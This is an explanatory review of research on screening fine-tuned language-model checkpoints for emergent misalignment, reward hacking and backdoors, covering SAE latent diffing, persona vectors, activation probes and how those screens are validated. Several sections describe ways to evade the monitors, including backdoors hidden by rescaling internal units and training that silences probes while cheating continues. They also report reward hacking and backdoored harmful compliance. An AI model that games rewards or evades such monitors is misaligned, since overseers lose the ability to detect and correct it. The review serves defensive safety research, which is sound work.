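Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with versions that they had fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code. Their SAE had learned its 2.1 million latents from a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. The comparison took four steps:

1. They ran the same 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning. The prompts invite misaligned answers, for example by asking what the model would do as ruler of the world.
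2. For each latent, they averaged the activity over all tokens and prompts and subtracted the "before" average from the "after" average.
3. They ranked the latents by this increase and kept the top 1,000.
4. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 and graded its answers. Ten latents stood out for producing misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

Suppose a latent's activations on a four-token prompt are 0, 0, 1 and 3 before fine-tuning and 2, 2, 3 and 5 afterward. The average activation rises by 2, from 1 to 3.

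The fourth step is needed because a latent can change without affecting the behavior in question. For example, a model that has learned bad car advice may also show more activity in latents about cars. Steering tests whether the latents affect the behavior. Adding the ten latents' directions made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned versions behave better.

The most powerful of the ten latents had the tenth-largest increase. It responds to toxic speech and to jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a character without scruples. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

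Once a developer knows which latent to watch, screening a checkpoint takes only the first two steps. In the study, these steps perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. But Wang and colleagues had chosen the latent using many of the same misaligned models, so the result is weak evidence of how often the screen would miss new ones.

Some latents also became less active. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the latent whose activity fell most is normally most active at the start of the assistant's reply. Restoring its activity brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models. A screen could therefore check for the loss of the usual assistant character as well as the appearance of a toxic one.

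### A rise before any visible misalignment

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, each totaling 6,000. With 5% bad examples, the toxic persona latent was substantially more active, but the misalignment score on the 44 prompts was still 0%. Misaligned answers did not appear until bad examples made up 25% of the mixture for health advice and 75% for code.

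Each of these mixtures produced a separate model, so the experiment shows that the latent is more sensitive to bad training data than the 44 prompts are. It doesn't show that the latent rises early in a run that later goes wrong, because the model trained on 5% bad data had finished training and showed no misbehavior.

Like the sharp transitions that researchers have looked for in training logs, a true early warning has to come before the bad behavior in the same run. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests this on 468 checkpoints. It defines

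lead time = step at which misalignment first reaches 6% − step at which the monitor first predicts that it has.

The alarm and the misalignment both occurred in 24 of 36 held-out runs. The alarm came before the misalignment in 4 of them, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in 4. The average lead was 0.4 training steps and the median was 0. For one combination, a Llama model trained on risky financial advice, the average lead was 10 steps. The monitor gave no advance notice in most of these runs, but one that raises the alarm at the same checkpoint as the misalignment can still save money if it costs less than a behavioral test.

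The 44 prompts are also a weak behavioral baseline. When Wang and colleagues tested a wider set of behaviors on the code mixtures, the tendency to write insecure code rose before the broader misalignment did. A developer who had asked the model for code and checked it for security flaws would have had an earlier warning too.

The reward-hacking model is better evidence for the toxic persona latent than the mixtures are, because it shows a latent chosen for one kind of failure responding to another. The model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of cheating on software tests. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, despite being more deceptive. The latent was more active in this model than in a version trained on honest solutions, but less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

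The toxic persona latent did not respond to every failure. Some models fine-tuned on human-written text, including code with real security flaws, gave both incoherent and misaligned answers, but the latent's activation barely changed. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment, because almost no misaligned answers remained once they excluded checkpoints that were too incoherent. A screen based on this latent would pass such a model, though anyone who read a few of its answers would notice the incoherence.

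### Why this was an easy case

Wang and colleagues give several reasons why their problem was easier than a real audit. They already knew what the misbehavior looked like and had prompts that produced it. A grading model could detect it without much sampling. The fine-tuning was brief, and the training data was so narrow that misalignment was likely to be among the largest internal changes.

To remove the first advantage, they replaced the 44 prompts with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona latent then ranked 58th of 2.1 million, and three sarcasm latents also made the top 75. A developer who read descriptions of the top 100 latents could have found all four. But two of the ten important latents fell outside the top 1,000. The steering step is also still a problem, because a developer can't grade steered answers for a behavior nobody has thought of.

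Ranking latents by how much they change would probably be less useful after broader training. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) note that the latents that change most need not cause the behavior, and they expect even fewer of them to do so when a model learns many things at once. Their alternative takes a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and uses gradients to estimate how much each latent contributed to the bad one. This method found more latents that control the behavior than ranking by change did. But it needs examples of the bad answers, so it can explain a failure that a behavioral test has already found but can't replace the test.

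In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers from the same field, to cancel out changes that any medical or legal training would cause. Still, most of the 200 latents with the largest increases or decreases were unrelated to alignment, and many concerned prompt structure or particular tokens.

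They chose about 30 promising latents per model by reading descriptions, and a fifth of these caused misalignment when steered. Latents picked at random from the same top 200 almost never did, so the descriptions helped identify the relevant ones. The size of a latent's change did not predict whether steering it would cause misalignment. A screen that flags any checkpoint with a large internal change would therefore mostly pick up changes in irrelevant latents.

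The themes were nevertheless the same in all four models. Latents for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, and latents for refusals, safety and the assistant's identity fell. This suggests that OpenAI's finding isn't specific to GPT-4o. But each model has its own SAE and latents, so a developer would have to repeat the search for every new model family.

### Persona vectors

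Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to track character without an SAE. The developer supplies the name and description of a trait, such as "evil". An automated procedure writes prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, collects the model's answers to both, and computes

persona vector = average activation in answers with the trait − average activation in answers without it.

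A developer calculates the vector in the same way as the direction in a safety scan, but from the model's own answers instead of a user's requests. To measure how far training has moved the model along this vector, the developer can run both versions on the same prompts, subtract the average activation before training from the average after it, and project the difference onto the vector. Suppose the vector, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8) and the average activation moves from (2, 1) to (4, 2). The difference is (2, 1), so the shift along the vector is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

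Anthropic tested the method on Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly for evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination. Steering with each vector produced the matching behavior. How strongly a fine-tuning dataset activated the vectors before training was also a good predictor of which traits a model would acquire from it.

A second experiment used real conversations from a public dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Fine-tuning on the samples that scored highest for a trait gave a model more of that trait than fine-tuning on random samples, and the lowest-scoring samples usually gave it less. The pattern held even after a language model had removed the samples that openly showed the trait, so a persona vector can detect something that a reader of the data would miss. These experiments rank training data, so they don't give a miss rate for checkpoints. They also don't cover traits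 that nobody thought to name.

### Whether a persona vector keeps its meaning

A developer who measures many checkpoints with one vector assumes that the vector means the same thing in all of them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* partly supports this assumption. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3-7B's training, and vectors from very early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, so an early vector can steer a model toward a trait and still measure that trait poorly. A change of size 1 along the final direction would register as about 0.3 along one of these early vectors.

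The same problem arises when a model plays different characters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction for the default assistant's preferences. When the model chose between two tasks, steering with this direction raised the average chance of choosing the favored task from about 5% to about 95% across six personas. On open-ended prompts, however, the same direction seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian, so its effect depended on the character.

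*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that vectors for the same trait differ between personas, and that probes work better for some personas than others. A developer normally extracts the vector from the well-behaved assistant and then uses it to detect checkpoints whose character has changed, so the vector may be least accurate on the checkpoints the screen is meant to catch.

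*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how close a model is to its usual assistant character along a single direction, but acknowledges that a persona probably doesn't correspond to one direction and may lie partly in the weights, where activations would not reveal it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which uses persona vectors to audit open models, leaves to future work whether its results survive fine-tuning. Until someone has tested this, a developer should periodically extract the vectors again and check that they agree with the old ones.

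### A reward-hacking monitor tested on mixtures

A screen trained only on extreme cases might fail on checkpoints in between. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained one LoRA adapter on ordinary instructions and another entirely on examples of reward hacking. They trained SAEs on the activations from both adapters, then fitted a linear classifier to tell the two apart. Their monitor averages the classifier's output over all the tokens of the written reasoning, or of the answer if there is no written reasoning, and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

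They then applied the monitor to adapters it had never seen, trained on data with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking. GPT-4o read the answers and decided which ones were hacks. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

| Reward hacking in the training data | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
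| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The monitor generalized quite well to the mixtures, with the weakest result for Llama at 5%. Its average score also tended to rise with the share of reward hacking, so a developer could use that average to rank checkpoints. Wilhelm and colleagues judged individual answers and set no cut-off for whole models, so the F1 scores can't be converted into a miss rate for checkpoints. F1 also excludes correctly passed answers, so the false-positive rate can't be calculated from it.

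They argue that activations often reveal reward hacking while the text still looks harmless. The F1 scores can't support this because they use GPT-4o's judgments of the text as ground truth, so a hack that the monitor correctly detected but GPT-4o missed would count as an error. The classifier also learned to separate two adapters trained on different datasets, so it may partly be detecting the style or subject matter of the reward-hacking dataset. A third adapter trained on the same tasks with honest answers would show how much.

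### Diffing for backdoors

Comparing a model before and after training is harder when the misbehavior needs a trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) applied OpenAI's approach to backdoors and found five latents in Qwen3-8B that changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of these latents caused a 96% drop in the success of a backdoor that had not been used to find them. But the researchers found the latents by running both models on prompts that contained the trigger, and their classifier separates triggered prompts from clean ones. A developer without the trigger couldn't use this method to judge a checkpoint.

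In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods that don't need the trigger. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model bring up whales, another made it comply with harmful requests, and a third made it criticize Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentioned him. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways and made a harder-to-detect variant of every model, which gave 12 test cases.

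Each method compares the backdoored model with the original and produces a ranked list of words:

- The weight method takes the main directions of ΔW in the matrices that write to the model's activations and translates them into words.
- The activation method does the same with the average difference in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts.
- The output method counts which tokens the fine-tuned model favors more than the original on ordinary text.

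The best versions of the weight and activation methods estimate how later layers will transform a direction before translating it into words. With this correction, the weight method ranked a word describing the backdoor's behavior in its top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. The activation method did so for only one of the six ordinary backdoored models. The output method ranked such a word first or second for three of those six.

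An attacker who knows how one of these methods works can defeat it. The table gives the best rank of any whale-related word, out of 72,558 words, for four versions of one whale backdoor.

| Version of the backdoored model | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words when the trigger is absent | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Internal units reordered and rescaled, with no effect on behavior | 101 | 2 | 1 |
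| Trained only in matrices that read the activations | 261 | 1 | 1 |

No method ranked the word highly in all four rows, but in every row at least one method put it first. A developer who might face such an attacker should therefore combine the weight method with one of the others, as Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend. Nobody tested a backdoor that used both kinds of evasion at once.

These ranks don't show how often an auditor would detect the backdoor, because the researchers had to know which word to look for to score a method, while a real auditor would have to spot it in a list. Bad examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, so the backdoor was a large part of what each model had learned. In a long, legitimate fine-tune with a few poisoned examples, other changes could push it far down the lists. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained only one model per case, and all the models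 were the same size.

Their clean controls matter most for judging a screen. For every backdoor, they trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Words about refusal ranked as highly in the control for one harmful-compliance backdoor as in the backdoored model. A separate method that searches for the trigger found it in several backdoored models, but also in their controls. Without the controls, both results would have looked like successful detections. The methods had detected what the fine-tuning data contained, whether or not the model had learned to misbehave from it.

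### Early detection or false alarm

When the toxic persona latent rises and the model still behaves well, the prompts may not have triggered the bad behavior. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they told the model to write its answer inside a Python template, which resembles the coding data, 22.3% of answers were misaligned at a 20% share of insecure code, and some were misaligned even at 5%.

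Wang and colleagues' models that scored 0% despite a raised latent might have failed a test like this. The evidence is indirect, because Wang and colleagues diluted the insecure code with secure code instead of conversations, and Dubiński and colleagues measured behavior but not the latent. Two results from retraining misaligned models also suggest this possibility. When Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned coding model on good health advice, its misalignment score fell to 0.5%, but the latent stayed above its original level. Dubiński and colleagues found that such models, after retraining on 10,000 helpful examples, can pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the insecure-code data.

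A rise can also precede bad behavior that would emerge with further training. The monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring* flagged five safe checkpoints, a false-positive rate of 2.0%, and all five came from runs that later became misaligned. Whether these flags count as errors depends on whether the screen is meant to judge the current checkpoint or predict how the run will turn out. Researchers should decide which before they measure a false-positive rate.

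The screen could also raise a false alarm. The toxic persona latent responds to offensive text and villainous characters, so its activation might rise in a harmless model trained to write crime fiction or moderate abusive posts. Wang and colleagues trained their aligned models on things like correct advice and secure code, so their results don't test this possibility. A developer who expects to review such fine-tunes would need to measure the latent in several known to be safe.

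A developer can investigate a rise in a latent by repeating the behavioral test with prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, as Dubiński and colleagues did. The developer can also train a control on the same prompts with good answers. If the latent rises just as much in the control, the subject matter probably explains it. If it rises only in the checkpoint under review and the new prompts reveal no problem, the developer still can't tell a hidden problem from a harmless change. Rejecting every such checkpoint would be hard to justify without a measured false-positive rate, but the rise is a good reason to test that checkpoint before the others.

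## Measuring how many unsafe checkpoints a screen misses

To measure a screen's error rates, researchers need checkpoints that they already know to be safe or unsafe. Without them, a high pass rate is hard to interpret. The forum post *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different if a test's sensitivity is 60% than if it is 99%. Suppose a screen never flags a safe checkpoint and passes 97 of 100. If its sensitivity is 60%, the 3 flagged checkpoints imply a total of 5 unsafe ones, so 2 of the 97 that passed are unsafe, whereas at 99% sensitivity almost none of them are.

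Researchers can validate a screen in seven steps:

1. Define "unsafe" as a behavior that someone can measure.
2. Build models with known flaws, and a clean control for each.
3. Set aside whole model families and training recipes for the final test.
4. Fix the screen's threshold before that test.
5. Report the misses with confidence bounds.
6. Run a cheap behavioral test on the same models.
7. Repeat the test whenever the model changes.

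### Deciding what counts as unsafe

Definitions of "unsafe" based on intent are hard to apply. As the forum post *Misalignment classifiers* notes, a model that fails a test of dangerous capabilities by mistake can give answers that look the same as those of a model that is sandbagging. A developer could instead call a checkpoint unsafe if, under any of several stated conditions, it complies with more than a fixed share of a list of harmful requests.

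The labels still depend on which model judges the answers. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge responses from conversations in which the user pressed the model to agree. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two judges agreed at 0.80, but the third agreed with them at only 0.24 and 0.28. With labels like these, many of a screen's apparent misses could be disagreements between judges.

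### Building flawed models and clean controls

Researchers usually plant the flaws themselves. When misalignment arises naturally, they often don't know the ground truth and can't easily control for other differences between models, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains.

*ToxScreen*, the benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, is an example of a planted test set. Hughes and colleagues built it from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each backdoor made a model do one of four things: comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, answer in an extremely negative tone, or speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he came up. The triggers included "pls", a stated year, various names for Joe Biden and Gen-Z slang. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data.

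For every configuration, Hughes and colleagues also trained a control on the same data without the poisoned examples. A screen that flags both models is probably detecting the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. But the controls' training data didn't include the trigger, so they can't show whether a screen detects the bad behavior or just an unusual phrase in the training data. A stricter control would be trained on the trigger followed by normal answers, as in Petrowitsch and colleagues' study of model diffing.

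The next step is to check whether the planted flaws work. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the strongest backdoor of each kind worked when the trigger was present.

| Goal | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
| Label harmful messages as safe | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
| Answer negatively | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
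| Criticize one person | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

In three of the 24 combinations, even the strongest backdoor worked at most 15% of the time. A screen that passes a model whose backdoor doesn't work has arguably made no mistake, so only models that meet the definition of unsafe should count toward the miss rate.

Controls need the same check. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes fine-tuning models on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. On a common test for emergent misalignment, 5.9% and 4.5% of these models' coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used deliberately bad code. If models like these served as controls, some of the screen's apparent false positives might be correct detections.

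### Which methods found the triggers

Hughes and colleagues tested whether an auditor could recover a backdoor's trigger by knowing which bad behavior to look for, but without training data or a reference model. Three methods that use gradients to construct an input never recovered the trigger. They produced general jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

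A simple look-up did much better. It added about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, one at a time, to about 150 test prompts, then ranked these candidates by how often the bad behavior followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

A real auditor would not know the trigger, so could not add it to the list. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any given token only 19% of the time. The auditor could try the whole vocabulary, but if the trigger were two tokens long, there would be more than 16 billion possibilities. The result therefore shows how well a trigger stands out once it is on the list, not how often an auditor would find it. The look-up is also a large behavioral test, since running 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers per model.

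A trigger can also rank first but barely stand out. In one Qwen model, 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful messages as safe. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues reasonably argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, but harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so weak refusals don't prove there is a backdoor.

An internal measurement helped separate triggers from jailbreaks. It estimates how strongly the input and the weights jointly affect a direction linked to the behavior, such as refusal. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so the measurement drops, while most jailbreak tokens reduce it less. Keeping only the candidates below a cut-off removed most of the false leads and nearly none of the real triggers. However, the paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 of the normal value when describing the method but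 uses 0.80 in its results, and readers can't tell whether the researchers chose 0.80 before or after seeing the data.

### Holding out families and freezing the threshold

If a developer divided the *ToxScreen* models at random, most test models would have close relatives in the training set, such as the same base model with the same trigger at a different poisoning rate. A detector could then do well by recognizing the training recipe, yet fail on unfamiliar kinds of models. Z-PEFT, for example, did worse than guessing on a type of adapter it had not seen. A better split would hold out every Gemma model, every model with a slang trigger and every model that criticizes Musk.

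Held-out triggers also have to differ enough from the known ones. When Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to have a backdoor triggered by names for Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, in up to 97% of tests. A screen's result on another president's name would therefore be weak evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar triggers.

Test prompts can leak in the same way. In Li and colleagues' original data, the numbers attached to prompts correlated with the labels, and some requests appeared in both the training and test sets. In a later study, they fixed the numbering and kept all copies of a request in the same set.

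The developer should then use the development models to choose the threshold, record it and not change it. Ideally, someone else holds the final test models, as in TrojAI's sealed tests. If the developer adjusts the threshold after seeing results on the test models, those models become development data and the next test needs new ones.

The report should give the number of unsafe models tested and missed for each kind of failure, with a confidence bound on each miss rate. By the formula for a perfect score, showing a miss rate below 5% for each of the six kinds of unsafe checkpoint would take 59 models of each kind, 354 in total, with no misses. Closely related models add less evidence, so *ToxScreen*'s 800 models, which share six base models and a few trigger types, provide far fewer than 800 independent tests. The report should also give a bound on the false-positive rate, measured on varied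 clean fine-tunes.

### Choosing a fair behavioral comparison

A screen can look impressive because it is compared with a weak baseline. Li and colleagues compared activation probes with several ways of judging the same models' responses. The probes' AUROC was about 0.40 higher than that of a script that looks for refusal phrases, but the script predicted the labels poorly, with an AUROC of 0.31 to 0.49 on the instruction-tuned models. The probes scored 0.98 at recognizing harmful requests, compared with 0.90 for a pool of language models trained to judge safety. At predicting unsafe responses, the probes scored 0.83 and the pool 0.84.

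A trivial feature may also perform as well as the screen. In an experiment where the model took on different personas, response length alone had an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama, so a probe that scored 0.99 there would have been no better than a word count.

*ToxScreen* found that TruthfulQA, a standard test on common misconceptions, was one of the signals of tampering that took the least compute. Backdoors changed the TruthfulQA score by up to 10 percentage points, while average scores on general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points. However, the difference is measured against the matched clean model, which the auditor in that scenario doesn't have.

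### Recognizing a request or predicting the response

Messenger's scanner passed a model that answered almost all harmful requests, although its activations still separated them from harmless ones. Li and colleagues wrote eleven checks, which they call gates, to establish what a probe's score means.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Data | The training pairs really differ in the concept |
| Layer | The layer lies in the middle or later part of the model, and the report shows how much the choice matters |
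| Shortcut | Paraphrasing the prompts lowers AUROC by less than 0.15 |
| Transfer | AUROC is at least 0.75 on kinds of harm left out of training |
| Length | Matching response lengths changes the probe's advantage by no more than 0.05 |
| Natural data | AUROC is at least 0.70 on real conversations |
| Input only | The probe beats one that reads only the input tokens' vectors by at least 0.10 |
| Permutation | The probe beats results from shuffled labels |
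| Obfuscation | The report states how far AUROC falls under a deliberate attack, with no pass mark |
| Triangulation | Three ways of intervening on the model agree on which prompts show the largest effects, with rank correlations of at least 0.6 |
| Specificity | Removing the direction barely harms the model's other abilities |

The first eight concern prediction, and the last two test whether the model uses the direction. The original probes passed five of the first eight and partly met the other three. Triangulation failed in all four model families, so the probes did not meet the standard for claiming that they had found the mechanism behind the behavior. Under an attack that altered the activations directly, AUROC fell to almost 0, so the probes ranked nearly every unsafe case below the safe ones.

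The later study, by Li and colleagues, tested prediction more directly by training a classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether judges would call the response unsafe. Its AUROC was 0.983 on Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.889 and 0.938 on three other models. On harmful requests alone, the Llama classifier still reached 0.973. A classifier that only recognized harmful requests would have scored about 0.5 there, because every request in that group is harmful.

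For example, a user asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model refused. A probe for harmful requests correctly gave the prompt a high score of 0.998, while the probe for unsafe responses correctly gave it a low score of 0.069.

This is good evidence that activations can predict a response, but it does not yet show that a classifier can screen checkpoints. Li and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on the same model. If further training stopped the model from refusing, an old classifier might keep predicting refusals. Training a new classifier for every checkpoint would require collecting and judging that checkpoint's responses, which is the behavioral test the screen was supposed to avoid. None of the eleven gates measures misses across checkpoints, so a probe that passed all of them would still need testing on held-out models.

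### Repeating the test after the model changes

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested whether probes stay accurate after a model is updated. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. The updates included several LoRA fine-tunes and several kinds of quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. Combining the updates with four kinds of probe, six layers and five random seeds gave 2,520 tests.

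| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
| The same, merged into the weights | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

Fine-tuning often harmed the probes' performance, while quantization did almost no harm. Probes for private information had large drops in performance in 57% of tests, compared with 36% for harmfulness probes and 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Small changes in AUROC could hide larger losses at a practical cut-off. For harmfulness probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

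Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information had usually moved rather than vanished. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs both versions of the model on the same ordinary prompts and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, so that the old probe can be used on them. In a smaller set of 216 tests, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The standard was lenient, because a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70.

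That repair suits probes that classify prompts. It could harm a screen that treats a change in the activations, such as a rotated refusal direction or a more active persona latent, as the warning sign, because the map might remove that change. Duan's results also come from only two fairly small models, and the many tests on each are closely related. They are still a strong reason to recheck a probe after any fine-tuning.

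### Training a model against its screen

Developers may also be tempted to use a screen's score in training, since a checkpoint that scores badly could presumably learn to score better. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested two ways of doing this with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The model learned to solve coding problems in an environment where it could also earn rewards by cheating on the tests.

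With reward shaping, an answer that the monitor flags earns a lower reward. With a direct penalty, the training program calculates how each weight affects the monitor's score and adjusts the weights to lower it. The difference matters because the average score can fall in two ways:

change in average score = effect of writing different answers + effect of scoring the same answers differently.

Reward shaping acts through the first term, but a direct penalty can act through the second. The model may then keep cheating while its activations change enough to avoid triggering the alarm.

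To check the monitors after training, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replayed 553 labeled responses, including 278 known to contain hacks, through the trained models. They had trained 12 models with direct penalties, using four monitors and three random seeds for each. After 720 training steps, the monitors flagged none of the hacking responses in any of the 12 runs, although hacking eventually returned in 10 of them. Hacking stayed low in the other two, so the lack of flags did not distinguish models in which hacking returned from those in which it didn't. After reward shaping, the monitors still flagged nearly all the hacking responses, and hacking stayed near zero.

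In one group of silent monitors, the scores still separated hacking tokens from ordinary ones, with a token-level AUROC above 0.99, but both kinds of token now scored below the old threshold. A new threshold might have restored the alarms, though nobody tested whether it would keep working as training continued.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a number game in which the model could peek at a forbidden file. The probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when training could act on its score directly, but stayed at 0.87 to 0.90 when the score affected only the reward. A newly fitted probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case. Unlike in the coding study, peeking nearly disappeared under both methods, so a failing monitor doesn't prove that the behavior has survived.

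Updating the probe during training can help. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models trained against a fixed harmfulness probe soon satisfied it completely but still gave harmful answers. Refitting the probe after each training step made harmful answers much rarer, and new probes could still detect harmfulness about as well as in the original models. These models rarely refused outright. For example, one answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish", slang for delicious food.

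A miss rate measured before a model is trained against a probe doesn't apply afterward. A developer who does this training should save a set of labeled texts, run them through each new checkpoint, and use the results to refit the probe or reset its threshold. The developer should also run a test on the checkpoint that wasn't used in training.

### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

Selection can weaken a screen even if nobody trains on its score. Suppose 2% of training runs have a flaw that affects every checkpoint. The screen has the same error rates as in the earlier examples, catching 85% of unsafe checkpoints and flagging 2.2% of safe ones. The developer screens k checkpoints from each run and releases the one with the best score, provided it passes. If the screen's misses are independent, then

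chance that a flawed run gets through = 1 − 0.85^k.

| Checkpoints screened per run | Flawed runs that get through | Released checkpoints that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 56% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 80% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 96% | 1.9% |

With one checkpoint per run, the screen reduces the risk from 2% to 0.3%. With 20, it barely reduces the risk, because a flawed run has 20 chances to produce a miss and the developer picks the checkpoint that looks cleanest. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so choosing among 20 would raise the risk less than this in practice. If the screen always gave all 20 the same result, the risk would stay at 0.3%. A developer can reduce the problem by looking at all the scores from a run, since one pass alongside 19 flags is weak evidence that the checkpoint is safe.

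Selection works better when a pool contains both safe and unsafe checkpoints, and it helps little when nearly all of them are unsafe. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has a 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.99) = 2% chance of being aligned. The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that choosing among finished models is much less dangerous than training against the detector, because selection doesn't train a model to pass. This difference shrinks if the developer keeps changing the training recipe until a model passes, because the developer is then adapting the recipe to the screen.

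### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

A planted flaw may be easier to detect than one that arises by accident. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that training can leave an obvious signature in the activations, which would give methods that read activations an unfair advantage. It proposes two measurements. The first is how accurately a classifier can tell the altered model's written reasoning from the original's, ideally 50%. The second involves translating the difference in activations into words and counting how many relate to the planted flaw, ideally none.

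These measurements assume that a realistic flawed model behaves much like the original on ordinary inputs. This is reasonable for a hidden backdoor, but not for every failure. Emergent misalignment broadly changes a model's character, so a test set that excluded all visibly changed models would make the screen look worse than it is.

Planted flaws can also be too simple. Hughes and colleagues say their own backdoors are not the most worrying kind, because the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model understanding its situation rather than on a few words. They also tried to make backdoors harder to notice by penalizing changes on ordinary inputs. With this penalty, the negative-tone backdoor still worked about 68% of the time, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that the method ruined, but the harmful-compliance backdoor's success rate fell from 39% to 9%. They did not measure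 how many of these backdoors a screen would miss.

Flaws that emerge from rewards are closer to real accidents. Ustaomeroglu and Qu built their main monitor by running invented examples of cheating through GPT-OSS-20B before it had learned to cheat. After reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat, the monitor flagged all 278 cheating responses and 14 of the 275 others. This is encouraging, but the prompt described the available cheats, and the researchers chose the threshold after looking at some of the later model's outputs. The test also covers responses from only one model, so it gives no miss rate for checkpoints.

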